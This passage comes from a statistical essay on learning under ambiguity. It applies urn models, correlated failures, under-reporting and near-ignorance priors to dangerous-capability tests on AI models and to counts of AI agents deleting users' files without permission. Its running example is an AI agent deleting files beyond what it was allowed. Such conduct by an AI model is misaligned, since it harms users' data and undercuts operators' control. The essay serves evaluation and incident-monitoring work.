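Economists have a theory of what a person can hope to learn when some causes stay the same and others keep changing. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, set it out with three scenarios. In each, a person sees one ball at a time from an urn of five balls, each either black or white. One of the five is a "coin ball", whose colour depends on a hidden toss of a fair coin. The scenarios differ in the other four balls:

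- *Known urn:* two of the other balls are black and two are white.
- *Fixed urn:* at least one of the other balls is black and at least one is white, and the person knows nothing more. All draws come from this one urn, and each ball goes back after the draw.
- *Changing urns:* each draw comes from a new urn. The coin ball has the same colour in all of them, but a new administrator chooses the other four each time. The administrators know nothing about earlier urns or draws, and their only instruction is to include at least one ball of each colour.

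A cautious person might judge a bet by its lowest probability of winning. The table gives that probability for a bet on black when the person rules out none of the permitted mixes of balls.

| | Before any draw | After one black ball | After a very long series, 60% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Fixed urn | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Changing urns | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

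Before any draw, the fixed urn and the first of the changing urns look the same. One to three of the other four balls are black, and the coin ball adds half a black ball on average, so the probability of black ranges from 0.30 to 0.70, as does the probability of white. The cautious person therefore prefers to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on, as in Ellsberg's example.

A black ball from the fixed urn is evidence about the urn that will supply the next ball, whereas one from the changing urns is evidence about the coin ball but not about what the next administrator will do. So the person would now rather bet on black from the fixed urn, although the difference between the two bets is small after one draw.

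After a very long series, the person knows the mix in the fixed urn and is indifferent between that urn and a known urn with the same record. In the changing urns, drawing 60% black suggests that the coin ball is black. But the next urn could still hold from two to four black balls, so the lowest probability of drawing black is 0.40 and the lowest probability of drawing white is 0.20. These add up to 0.60, and further sampling will not raise the total to 1.

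### Why some ambiguity lasts

Epstein and Schneider's model has three main parts. A parameter θ represents whatever stays the same and can therefore be learned, such as the colour of the coin ball. A set of priors represents ambiguity about θ before the data arrive. A set of likelihoods represents the features that keep changing, and any likelihood in the set may apply to any draw, regardless of which one applied to the previous draw. To predict the next draw, the person combines each posterior for θ with each likelihood in the set.

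The fixed urn has many priors and one likelihood. Every member of the credal committee assigns a black ball the same probability under a given mix, so they interpret the evidence in the same way and their opinions converge, provided each gave the true mix some probability at the start. Epstein and Schneider also have a rule for discarding theories that explain the past draws badly, which removes members who ruled out the truth. Under that rule, opinions about the coin ball can still converge when the urns change and there is one prior with many likelihoods, but the whole set of likelihoods applies again to the next draw.

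In the capability test, θ is whether the model has the capability, and the changing features are whatever makes d differ between attempts. Even if the evaluators eventually become certain that the model can break into networks, they can't say whether the next test will reveal this capability with probability 0.3 or 0.9. That uncertainty matters a good deal if they plan to use the same test on the next model, but not if they only want to know about this one.

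The range can also widen before it narrows. With the changing urns, suppose the person keeps every explanation of the past. After five draws of which three are black, the probability that the coin ball is black lies between 0.37 and 0.82. After ten draws of which six are black, it lies between 0.26 and 0.95. If every urn had only one other black ball, the six black draws are strong evidence for a black coin ball. If every urn had three, the four white draws are evidence for a white one. Both arguments get stronger as the record grows. Epstein and Schneider find the same early widening when the person discards only the worst explanations, but the range then narrows once the record is long enough to make both of these explanations implausible.

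Their application to the stock market shows how large the lasting part can be next to ordinary sampling error. An investor estimates the average monthly return from t months of data, and considers possible any value within

λ̄ + σb/√t

of the sample average. Here σ is the volatility of monthly returns, b depends on how readily the investor discards theories, and λ̄ bounds the effect of poorly understood factors that change every month. (It has nothing to do with the incident rate λ.) Using American stock returns from 1926 to 2004, Epstein and Schneider put σ at about 5.5% a month, and in one calculation they set b at 1.96 and λ̄ at 0.1%. After 35 years of data, the term that shrinks is still about 0.5% a month, five times the permanent one. It would take more than 900 years to bring the two level. With data this noisy, whether the changing factors can ever be learned makes little difference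 for a long time, although the value of λ̄ is the economists' own illustrative choice.

Real people may not learn in this way. Moreno and Rosokha (2016), in *Learning Under Compound Risk vs. Learning Under Ambiguity*, had subjects choose between bets on urns while watching a series of draws with replacement, and found that they updated differently for urns with known odds and urns with unknown odds. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* starts from an earlier experiment in which learning did not eliminate choices that break the rules of expected utility, and offers a model in which ambiguity can last even with a single urn. These findings concern how people behave, so they don't undermine the argument that someone who is sure that the urn is fixed has good reason to trust a long record.

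### Who decides what can be learned

The model takes the division between learnable and unlearnable features as an input. Epstein and Schneider say that they don't explain which features a person tries to learn, and that the size of the set of likelihoods is subjective and may differ between people who know the same facts. So their result that ambiguity persists in the changing urns follows from the assumption that nobody can learn how administrators behave. If administrators favoured black balls, a person who had allowed for that possibility could learn it from the draws.

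Epstein and Schneider reply that an ordinary Bayesian makes the same kind of choice, only a more extreme one, by assuming that everything except pure chance can be learned. This seems right, and it means that neither assumption is a neutral default. They concede that their model has no foundation in axioms, unlike the standard Bayesian model of repeated trials. In the standard model, a person considers the order of the results irrelevant, and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who does so must treat the results as independent draws with one unknown probability.

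Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, give axioms for a closely related model and explain where they think the Bayesian argument goes too far. In their example, many different people toss the same coin. Each outcome depends on the coin's fixed bias and on how that person tosses, which nobody understands well. The evidence is symmetric because there is no reason to treat one person's toss differently from another's, but this doesn't show that everyone tosses the same way. Epstein and Seo therefore describe each toss by the same interval of probabilities for heads and let any value in the interval apply to any toss.

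This version also makes the input a little less rigid, because the person has a probability distribution over intervals. These may include intervals of zero width, meaning that the way of tossing doesn't matter. If that is true and the person has allowed for it, they will eventually learn it from the data, but someone who starts out certain that the interval is wide never will.

A long record can reveal that d varies in some obvious way, but it can't prove that d has been constant, much less that it will stay so, because, as Epstein and Schneider point out, many processes with changing probabilities look exactly like a constant one in any finite sample.

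"Unlearnable" usually has a weaker meaning for evaluators than it does for the urns, because evaluators can read the logs of a failed attempt, compare prompts or ask a second team to try. The detection rate is unlearnable only for someone who has a list of results and can't find out how they were produced.

### When ten tests fail for one reason

All the calculations so far multiply the likelihoods of the separate results. Halpern and Pucella note that this assumes independence. Whether d is fixed or varies, once we know its value for each test, learning that one test failed must not change the probability that the others will fail.

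Suppose the network test comes back negative ten times in a row. If the results are independent, the highest likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.047, and the upper posterior falls from 0.20 to about 0.012. The answer is the same whether d is fixed or varies between tests, because d = 0.3 is the worst case for every negative result. Ten negative results therefore look reassuring even to someone who is very unsure about the detection rate.

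If every attempt used the same poor prompting method, and the model would have failed with it however often the evaluators tried, the ten results give no more evidence than one. Their likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.95, as for a single test, and the upper posterior stays at 0.156.

A test with a detection rate of 0.3 may have an independent 30% chance of catching any capable model on each attempt, or it may catch 30% of capable models every time and never catch the rest. The chance that it misses a capable model ten times in a row is about 3% in the first case and 70% in the second. Running the test once on each capable model can't distinguish the two cases, because the test would catch about 30% of the models in both.

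A small chance of a shared failure can weaken the evidence from a long run of negatives. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the prompting method never works on a capable model, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds independently one time in three. A single test still has d = 0.3, but the probability that a capable model fails all ten tests is about 0.116 instead of 0.028, and the posterior is 0.046 instead of 0.012. No matter how many tests the evaluators run with that method, a capable model has at least a 10% chance of failing all of them.

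The figure of 0.156 also assumes that false alarms are shared, so that an incapable model that tests negative once would test negative every time. If false alarms happen independently, perhaps because an automatic grader occasionally misreads a log, an incapable model has only a 60% chance of ten negatives, compared with 70% for a capable model whose negatives all have one cause. Under these assumptions, ten negatives would slightly raise the probability of the capability, from 0.20 to 0.23. This result is odd but correct, because an incapable model would be more likely than a capable one to test positive at least once.

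A person can be uncertain about how results are related without being especially uncertain about each result. *Ambiguous Correlation* (Epstein and Halevy, 2017) describes two urns, each holding two balls that may be red or black, with the same scant information given about both. One ball is drawn from each urn. A bet that the colours match is attractive if the urns are alike and poor if one leans red and the other black, while the reverse is true of a bet that the colours differ. A cautious person may prefer betting on red from one urn to betting on a match, and betting on black from that urn to betting on a mismatch. No single set of probabilities allows both preferences, because the probabilities of red and black add up to one, as do those of a match and a mismatch. The paper's laboratory experiment found evidence that people are sensitive to this kind of uncertainty, and that this sensitivity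 overlaps only partly with the dislike of unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn.

### How to choose a structure

Whether to use a single d or several depends on what changed between the tests. A single d is reasonable if the same model faced the same task with the same prompt, tools and time limit, and only the randomness in its answers differed. If different teams designed their own prompts, d probably varied. If some conditions stayed the same and others changed, such as when tests shared a set of tools but used different prompts, an intermediate structure like the one in the table is better than either extreme. *De Finetti meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo, 2014) describes such a case with urns in which a share of the balls is common to all and the rest differ in ways nobody understands, so only the common part can be learned.

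They also propose bets that reveal which view a person holds, and one of these adapts easily to capability tests. A model that definitely has the capability is tested twice. A ticket pays $10 if the first test detects the capability and $10 if the second test misses it. If both tests share a single d, the expected payment is 10d + 10(1 − d), which is $10 whatever d is. If d can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 on each test, the worst case is d = 0.3 on the first test and d = 0.9 on the second, which gives an expected payment of $4. An evaluator who judges by the worst case and would not pay $10 for the ticket doesn't believe that the rate is fixed.

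Repeated trials on models with a confirmed capability provide better evidence than introspection. If d is 0.5 on every attempt, the success rate in batches of ten independent attempts should typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points. A much wider spread suggests that d changes between batches or that attempts within a batch share a cause of failure. Comparing batches by prompt, model and team can show which explanation is right. As explained above, the trials need several attempts per model. Their results apply to a new model only if it resembles the ones tested.

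If evaluators can't settle whether d is fixed, they can use the range for a varying d, which is wider and always contains the range for a fixed one. But this doesn't protect against shared causes of failure, since ten failures brought the upper posterior down to 0.012 under both assumptions. Protecting against shared causes requires different tests. Suppose attempts with the same prompting method always succeed or fail together, while different methods fail independently, and each method has a detection rate of at least 0.3. Ten negatives from one method leave the upper posterior at 0.156, but two negatives from each of five methods bring it down to about 0.05. The methods also have to differ in whatever causes the failures, so five prompts that all leave the model too little time to finish count as one method.

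## Incident counts when an unknown share is reported

In a capability test, evaluators know how many attempts the model made and how many failed. An incident database has no such total. It contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. The search for cases of an AI agent deleting files without permission found three entries in a year. Suppose the analyst's best information is that the share of these incidents that reach the database, r, is between 0.05 and 0.5. The three reports then give the analyst some information about the incident rate λ, but more reports of the same kind will widen the range of estimates.

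### From incidents to reports

Let N be the number of incidents that actually happen in time T. Under the Poisson model, N has mean λT. If each incident reaches the record with probability r, independently of the others, the number of reports k has a binomial distribution once N is given. To find the probability of k reports, we add up the ways to get them over every N from k upwards:

P(k) = sum over N of [(λT)^N · e^(−λT) / N!] × [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] · r^k · (1 − r)^(N−k)

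The two N! terms cancel. Writing j = N − k for the number of unreported incidents, and moving everything that doesn't involve j outside the sum, we get

P(k) = [(rλT)^k · e^(−λT) / k!] × sum over j of [(1 − r)λT]^j / j!

The remaining sum is the series for e^((1−r)λT). Multiplied by e^(−λT), it gives e^(−rλT), so

P(k) = (rλT)^k · e^(−rλT) / k!

The first section used this formula without proof. Removing incidents at random from a Poisson count leaves another Poisson count with a smaller mean, a property known as *thinning*. *Bayesian Estimation of Incomplete Data Using Conditionally Specified Priors* (Sarabia and Shahtahmassebi, 2015) attributes this model of under-reporting to a 1998 paper by Moreno and Girón.

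The unreported incidents also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean (1 − r)λT. For given λ and r, their number is independent of the number of reports, so many reports in a year are not evidence that few incidents went unreported.

A single count can't separate r from λ, because they appear only as a product. Looking at many years separately doesn't help, because the likelihood of the counts depends only on their total and on rλ. Six incidents a year with half of them reported and 60 a year with one in twenty reported would give the same distribution of reports in every year. Statisticians say that λ and r are *not identifiable*. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, point out that full reporting (r = 1), with λ equal to the rate of reports, is always one of the solutions. Counts alone therefore can't disprove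 the claim that every incident is reported.

The amount of use can be a third unknown. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that raw counts of AI incidents combine the effects of the tendency to report, the scale of deployment and the frequency of harm per use. If analysts know the hours of use, T, only to within a factor of three, the rate per hour is uncertain by a further factor of three.

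An analyst can get a single answer by putting a prior on the reporting rate r, but the answer then depends heavily on that prior. In *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, Bradshaw and Blei (2024) base their priors on national crime statistics and describe these priors as a "tiebreaker".

### Reporting shares estimated from time series

For infectious diseases, it seems possible to estimate the reporting share from the reports themselves, because one case leads to another. Slater and Bebeziqi (2025), in *Modelling Under-Reported Data*, study a model in which the expected number of cases each week is a constant plus a multiple φ of the previous week's cases. If doctors report only some of the cases, the link between successive weeks looks weaker than it is. They show that the mean, variance and week-to-week correlation of the reports together determine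 the constant, φ and the reporting share.

For example, suppose φ is 0.5. With full reporting, the variance of the weekly counts is 1.33 times the mean, and the correlation between successive weeks is 0.5. If doctors report a third of the cases, these figures drop to 1.11 and 0.2. A less contagious disease with full reporting could also have a correlation of 0.2, but its variance would be only 1.04 times the mean. The sampling error in the ratio of variance to mean is about √(2/n) for n weekly counts, so an analyst using that ratio alone would need about thirty years of data to tell 1.04 from 1.11.

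The method also needs the right *lag structure*, meaning how a case's influence spreads over the following weeks. Bracher (2019), in *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"*, re-examined a study of human papillomavirus in Girona, Spain, that had estimated the reporting share at 0.33 on the assumption that cases in one week directly influence only the next week's. Using a slightly simplified version of the study's model, Bracher showed that if the influence can instead fade gradually over several weeks, every reporting share from 0.33 to 1 gives exactly the same distribution of reports. The true number of cases could then be anywhere from about 1.1 a week, if all are reported, to about 3.4 a week, if a third are. Gradual fading is also the more plausible assumption here, because the lesions usually take two to three months to develop.

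Bracher and Held (2020), in *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models*, reach a similar conclusion for a broader family of models. They find that models with different reporting shares can fit almost identically, so analysts must get the share from outside knowledge and should check how much their results change when they vary it. Slater and Bebeziqi are more optimistic. They argue that the extra terms that cause the problem have no concrete interpretation in their model, and that analysts with data from several regions can often assume that some parameters are the same in all of them.

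The disagreement matters little for the file deletions. In the simple Poisson model, one deletion doesn't cause another, so counts from different periods are uncorrelated whatever r is, and Slater and Bebeziqi agree that a model with no link between periods can't be identified. Real deletions may come in clusters, perhaps after a faulty update, but an analyst would have to know how such clusters develop before using them to estimate the reporting share.

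### The range of estimates for three reports a year

Suppose the analyst's prior for λ is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 0.5, which has a mean of 4 incidents a year. For a fixed r, the factor r^k in the likelihood is the same for every λ and cancels, so the gamma–Poisson update from the first section gives a posterior with shape 2 + k and rate 0.5 + rT. The posterior mean is therefore

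E(λ | k, r) = (2 + k) / (0.5 + rT)

It falls as r rises, so the generalized Bayes rule takes its upper bound from r = 0.05 and its lower bound from r = 0.5. If the record continues to grow by three reports a year, the bounds are as follows:

| Years | Reports | Lower posterior mean | Upper posterior mean | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.0 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 30 | 5.8 | 32 | 5.5 |
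| 100 | 300 | 6.0 | 55 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | – | 6 | 60 | 10 |

Before the first report, the estimate of λ is 4 for every value of r because the prior is the same. As data accumulate, the prior matters less, and the same reports imply a different number of incidents for each value of r. In the long run, the estimate of rλ approaches 3 a year, so the estimate of λ approaches 3/0.5 = 6 if r = 0.5 and 3/0.05 = 60 if r = 0.05. The upper bound takes longer to reach its limit because a century of records with r = 0.05 provides only as much information as five years of full observation.

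The last column of the table is (0.5 + 0.5T)/(0.5 + 0.05T), which doesn't depend on the number of reports, so the relative uncertainty after a given time is the same whether the record has many incidents or few. As T grows, the ratio tends to 0.5/0.05 = 10, the ratio between the highest and lowest reporting shares.

For any single value of r, the estimate becomes more precise over time. The standard deviation of the posterior is its mean divided by √(2 + k), or about 6% of the mean after 100 years. Someone who believed r was 0.5 would then put λ at 6.0, give or take 0.3, and someone who believed it was 0.05 would put it at 55, give or take 3, so at least one of them would be confident and badly wrong.

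The fairly narrow range after one year comes mostly from the prior. With the vaguer prior from the first section (shape 1, rate 0.1), three reports in a year give a posterior mean between 6.7 and 27. A strong prior keeps the range narrow for longer, but it doesn't protect against a wrong value of r because it contains no information about r.

Economists would call λ *partially identified*, because even unlimited data would only narrow it to a range. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds of this kind, developed by the economist Charles Manski, for comparisons based on AI incident databases. These bounds widen as the fraction of unreported incidents rises.

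The growing range is not dilation, which would require every possible count to produce a range containing the prior mean of 4. After T years, the range contains 4 only if the number of reports is between 0.2T and 2T, the numbers that a rate of 4 would produce on average with r = 0.05 and r = 0.5. A steady three reports a year is more than a rate of 4 would produce on average under any allowed value of r, so every value of r raises the estimate. The lower bound near 6 is enough for an operator who would withdraw the agent if it deleted files more than five times a year, whether the true figure is 6 or 60.

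### Reporting shares that change from year to year

With the network tests, the range of posteriors widened if the detection rate could change between attempts. With the incident counts, letting r change from year to year makes no difference to the bounds. If r_i is the reporting share in year i and k_i is the number of reports, the likelihood of the whole record is proportional to

(product of r_i^k_i) × λ^(total reports) × e^(−λ · sum of r_i)

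The product of the r_i^k_i terms doesn't contain λ, so it cancels, and the posterior mean is (2 + total reports)/(0.5 + sum of r_i). The reporting shares affect this mean only through their average, which must be between 0.05 and 0.5. The mean is therefore lowest with a constant r of 0.5 and highest with a constant r of 0.05.

Varying the detection rate d mattered in the network tests because an incapable model's results don't depend on d. Pairing a high d with the one success made the capability hypothesis fit better and left the rival hypothesis's fit unchanged. Pairing a high reporting rate r with the years that had the most reports improves the fit of every incident rate by the same factor, so it doesn't favour any of them.

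This assumes that λ stays constant, and many people consult incident records to find out whether it does. Suppose reports rise from three a year to six, and both figures are long-run averages. If r is unknown but the same throughout, it cancels from the comparison, and incidents have doubled. But if r can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 in each period, the new incident rate could be anywhere from a fifth of the old one to twenty times it. Bradshaw and Blei describe a real case in which reports of sexual assault at American colleges grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. The increase could mean that there were more assaults or that more victims were willing to come forward.

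Mengesha and colleagues use trends instead of absolute numbers partly because stable biases distort trends less. But the biases may not be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, identifies two influences on the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect, growing under-reporting, is probably much stronger.

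Comparisons between groups can still be informative when reporting rates vary somewhat. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, look for groups that file more reports than their share of the population would suggest. Suppose a group files 1.75 times as many reports as its population share would suggest, and its ratio of reports to actual harms is at most 1.25 times the average. Then its risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average, even if the overall reporting share is unknown.

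Drug safety researchers have a related method for absolute risks. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* gives two conditions under which the share of a drug's reports that mention a side effect is an upper limit on its risk. Patients must have no more adverse episodes than exposures to the drug, and episodes involving the side effect must be at least as likely to be reported as adverse episodes in general. In the paper's example, the side effect appears in 2.5% of reports, while the true risk is 0.49%. An analyst could try this with AI incidents, but the reporting condition is most plausible for serious harms with a recognized link to the product.

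### When reporting depends on how common incidents are

So far, the unknown reporting share r has been the same for every candidate value of λ. If attention or boredom affects reporting, however, r will be different with 5 deletions a year than with 50, and the range of estimates can be much wider. The shortcut by Caprio and colleagues lets the likelihood for each λ go to its own extreme. The resulting bounds were too wide when r was the same for every λ, but here r can actually vary with λ.

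For the record with three reports in one year, the posterior mean lies between 5.0 and 9.1 under a common r, but it can fall outside that range if r depends on the rate of deletions. If people report half of all deletions when there are fewer than about three a year and only one in twenty when there are more, the posterior mean drops to about 2.9, because a rate just below three could produce three reports fairly easily, while a rate of ten would hardly ever do so. If people instead report one in twenty when there are fewer than twelve a year and about one in four when there are more, perhaps because journalists start to take an interest, the posterior mean rises to about 12.

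If three reports kept arriving each year, any dependence of r on λ that changes smoothly would eventually lead to an estimate between 6 and 60 incidents a year, because only those rates can produce three reports a year with an allowed value of r. A sudden jump in r can prevent this. If r jumps from 0.05 to 0.5 at a rate of 20 incidents a year, the expected number of reports jumps from 1 to 10, and no incident rate would explain a long record of three reports a year. Such a record would give an analyst good reason to doubt the assumed dependence.

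### An empty record

If the database contains no deletions, the posterior mean is 2/(0.5 + rT). After one year it is between 2.0 and 3.6, which is a tenth to a half lower than the initial estimate of 4. After ten years it is between 0.36 and 2.0, and after a century it would be between 0.04 and 0.36. The upper bound is then still about nine times the lower, but both are approaching zero, because if no reports ever arrive, the incident rate must be zero for any reporting share above zero. If r could be zero, the upper bound would stay at 4 no matter how many years passed without a report.

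Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, call the stage before any recorded incident "No Evidenced Occurrence". They attribute the empty record to limits in detection and reporting, not to a guaranteed absence of harm. Empty records are common even where harm certainly exists. In Bradshaw and Blei's data, 42% of the annual college records contain no reported assaults, and 22% of the colleges reported none in six years. Some colleges with as many as 36,000 students reported none in a given year.

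Medical researchers use the *rule of three* for events that they have never observed. If none of n patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, since a risk of 3/n would leave about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask two questions before they interpret a count of zero: how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients took part and for how long. For an incident record, the answers are r and T. The chance of no reports is e^(−rλT), which is 5% when rλT is about 3, so the rule becomes

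upper 95% limit for λ = 3 / (rT)

After ten years without a report, the upper limit on the incident rate is 0.3 a year if every incident is reported (r = 1), 0.6 if r = 0.5, and 6 if r = 0.05. If r is known only to be at least 0.05, ruling out more than one incident a year takes 60 years without a report.

The rule of three uses no prior, so it is a useful check on the earlier figures. With r = 0.05, one year without reports lowers the 95th percentile of the gamma distribution from 9.5 to 8.6, while the rule of three gives a limit of 60. The 8.6 figure is low almost entirely because of the prior.

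*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators' guidance recommends the rule of three for some side effects that first appear after a drug goes on sale, with n as the number of patients studied. The guidance advises against calculating the frequency from voluntary reports. The rule can, however, make a rare side effect look more common than it is. If 300 patients took part in the trials, it gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1%.

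A missing report is also weaker evidence than an explicit statement that nothing happened. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents say they had no burglary with one where only 10% say so. If people answer truthfully, the first city's answers are much better evidence that burglary is rare. Most incident databases don't collect reports that nothing happened, so an operator whose agent deleted nothing looks the same in them as one who didn't report ten deletions.

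If r depends on λ, an empty record may not be reassuring. Suppose again that people report half of the incidents when there are fewer than four a year and one in twenty when there are more. One year without reports then raises the estimate from 4 to 4.3, because a rate of two or three a year would probably have produced a report, while a rate of eight might well not have. After ten such years, the estimate is still 3.9, whereas it could be at most 2.0 if r were the same for every λ.

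### False and duplicate reports

Some entries in a record may not describe a real incident. A user might blame the agent for files that a failing disk destroyed. If such false reports arrive at a rate of φ a year, the expected number of reports in T years is (rλ + φ)T. Three reports a year then imply, in the long run, that

λ = (3 − φ) / r

Suppose φ may be between 0 and 2. The upper bound is still 60, because it comes from φ = 0 and r = 0.05. The lower bound drops from 6 to 2, because two of the three reports each year may be false and r may be 0.5, so the range now covers a factor of 30 instead of 10. With only one year of data and the same gamma prior, the lower bound drops from 5.0 to 3.2. If φ may be as high as 3, false reports could account for the whole record, and the lower bound tends to zero. False reports don't affect the calculation for an empty record, because the chance of receiving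 no false reports is the same for every λ.

Dai and colleagues derive a version of this correction for reports by individual users. In plain terms, the share of users who suffer harm is

(share who report − false-report rate) / (true-report rate − false-report rate)

where the true-report rate is the probability that a harmed user files a report, and the false-report rate is the probability that an unharmed one does. Suppose 1% of users file a report and half of the harmed users would do so. If unharmed users never report, 2% of users suffered harm. If 0.5% of unharmed users report, the figure is 1%, and if 1% of them do, it is zero. Small false-report rates matter this much because there are so many more unharmed users than harmed ones. Dai and colleagues note that neither rate can be estimated from the reports themselves.

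Mengesha and colleagues treat public databases as a "hard lower bound" on harm, because there can't be less harm than is already on record. This is right for the number of harmful events if every entry is genuine. If some entries are false, the bound may still hold, because unreported cases may well outnumber them. But in their case study of chatbots and self-harm, three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 describe safety tests, so the bound also depends on what the analyst counts as an incident.

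Duplicates lower the bound in a similar way. If each reported incident produces m entries on average, a long-run average of three entries a year implies that λ = 3/(mr). If m could be as high as 2, the lower bound falls from 6 to 3. According to Abraham and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents in October 2025, or about 4.4 reports per incident. The database groups reports by incident, so counting incidents avoids most of the problem. Its editors still have to decide which reports describe the same event, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a tool to help them by matching each new report to existing incidents.

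In some sources, duplicate reports can't be separated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses notices that platforms receive under the European Union's Digital Services Act, where several users may complain about the same item. The paper's index counts every notice, at the acknowledged risk of overstating the number of incidents.

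## When weak prior beliefs and imperfect observation prevent learning

The calculations so far began with fairly definite priors, such as 10% to 30% for the break-in capability or a gamma distribution with a mean of 4 deletions a year. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a new kind of AI system may want to assume much less. The weakest prior is the set of all probability distributions, which gives every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Statisticians call such probabilities *vacuous*.

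Nobody can learn anything by starting from the set of all prior distributions. Walley proved that such vacuous prior beliefs lead to vacuous posterior beliefs, whatever the data and however much of it there is. Suppose evaluators want to know what share θ of new models can break into the test network, and a perfect test shows that four of the first twenty can. The set includes a distribution that puts all its probability on θ = 99.9%. The test results are extremely improbable under this distribution but not impossible, so Bayes' theorem leaves its probability of one unchanged. The next model therefore still has a 99.9% chance of being capable under this distribution, and a 0.1% chance under another that puts all its probability on θ = 0.1%.

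### Priors designed to allow learning

Vacuous probabilities are attractive because they follow from two principles that seem reasonable for someone who knows nothing. Under the *symmetry principle*, the analyst should not favour any outcome over another. Under the *embedding principle*, the probability of an event should not depend on how finely the analyst divides up the possibilities. Equal probabilities satisfy symmetry but not embedding. If the two possibilities are that the next model has a capability or lacks it, equal probabilities give a 1/2 chance that it has the capability. If the analyst splits "has it" into "has it partly" and "has it fully", the chance rises to 2/3 without any new evidence. Walley proved that only vacuous probabilities satisfy both principles.

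His way out was the *near-ignorance prior*, a set of priors that is vacuous about some quantities but not about all of them. The best-known example is the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. With two categories, it uses beta distributions, which are flexible curves over the values from 0 to 1. Each one carries as much information as s earlier observations, of which a fraction t showed the capability. The analyst fixes s and lets t be anything between 0 and 1. Before any data, the probability that the next model is capable equals t, so it is vacuous. After n capable models among N, it is

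(n + st) / (N + s)

The lower and upper probabilities are therefore n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s). With s = 2, observing 4 capable models out of 20 gives a range of 0.18 to 0.27, and observing 40 out of 200 gives a range of 0.20 to 0.21.

The drawback is that the analyst is not ignorant about everything. *New Prior Near-ignorance Models on the Simplex* (Mangili and Benavoli, 2013) illustrates this with the product θ(1 − θ), which can be as large as 1/4. Complete ignorance would require an upper expectation of 1/4, but the imprecise Dirichlet model gives 1/6 when s = 2. Only someone who was sure that exactly half of all models have the capability would expect 1/4, and the imprecise Dirichlet model excludes that belief. It also excludes certainty that θ is 99.9%.

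### What happens when tests can err

The evaluators' real test misses some capable models and flags some incapable ones. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that such errors remove the advantage of near-ignorance. The paper considers a variable that nobody can observe directly and a second variable, such as a test result, that depends on the first through known probabilities. It proves that if the likelihood of the observed data is continuous in θ and above zero for every θ, then any continuous function of θ that had a vacuous expectation before the data still has one afterwards.

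Their main example is a medical test that doctors use on many people to learn what proportion of a population is ill. It has the same structure as the network test. A randomly chosen model tests positive with probability

dθ + f(1 − θ)

With d = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the probability of a positive result lies between 0.05 and 0.80 whatever θ is. Both positive and negative results are therefore always possible, so any record of results has a likelihood above zero for every θ. After four positives in twenty tests, the probability that the next model is capable still ranges from 0 to 1, and a thousand tests would not change that. The range was already this wide before testing, so this isn't dilation.

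Comparing the record's likelihood at different values of θ shows why. Four positives in twenty are about 17 million times as likely if 20% of models are capable as if all of them are. That would persuade nearly everyone, but not a person who began with odds of a trillion to one in favor of practically all models being capable. Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, describe how such a person would conclude that each negative result is probably a mistake by the test.

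The imprecise Dirichlet model includes this person, because t can be as close to 1 as we like. A better test only raises the prior odds needed. If both error rates were one in a million, the likelihood ratio for the same record would be more than 10⁹⁰, and the set would still contain priors with stronger odds than that. At an error rate of exactly zero, however, sixteen negative results are impossible if all models are capable, so no prior odds can outweigh them. The range therefore jumps from 0–1 to 0.18–0.27 when the error rate goes from tiny to zero.

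An ordinary Bayesian analysis with a single uniform prior gives practically the same answer for a test with an error rate of one in a million as for a perfect test, and people normally ignore errors that small. Piatti and colleagues conclude that analysts should judge how large an error is relative to how weak their prior beliefs are.

For the imprecise Dirichlet model, they also prove exactly when learning is possible. The condition depends on the table of observation probabilities:

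| | Model has the capability | Model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | d | f |
| Negative result | 1 − d | 1 − f |

The upper probability that the next model is capable drops below 1 only after a result that a capable model could never produce, and the lower probability rises above 0 only after a result that an incapable model could never produce. Sometimes, therefore, only one of them can move. If the false positive rate f is exactly 0 and the detection rate d is 0.8, four positives in twenty tests give a range from 0.22 to 1, because each positive must come from a capable model but the negatives could all be misses. If d is 1 and f is above 0, only the upper probability can move.

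The same holds for counts. *A discussion on learning and prior ignorance for sets of priors* (Benavoli and Zaffalon, 2011) shows that for a broad family of models, including the Poisson, suitable sets of priors can combine near-ignorance with learning. One such set contains all gamma distributions with shape up to 2 and rate up to 1, whose means cover every positive number. With a known reporting share of 0.5, three reports in a year give posterior means between 2 and 10 incidents. But if there is any chance of a false report, however small, the lower bound falls to 0, because the set includes priors with nearly all their probability close to zero, and under those priors all three reports are probably false.

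### Attempts to get around the result

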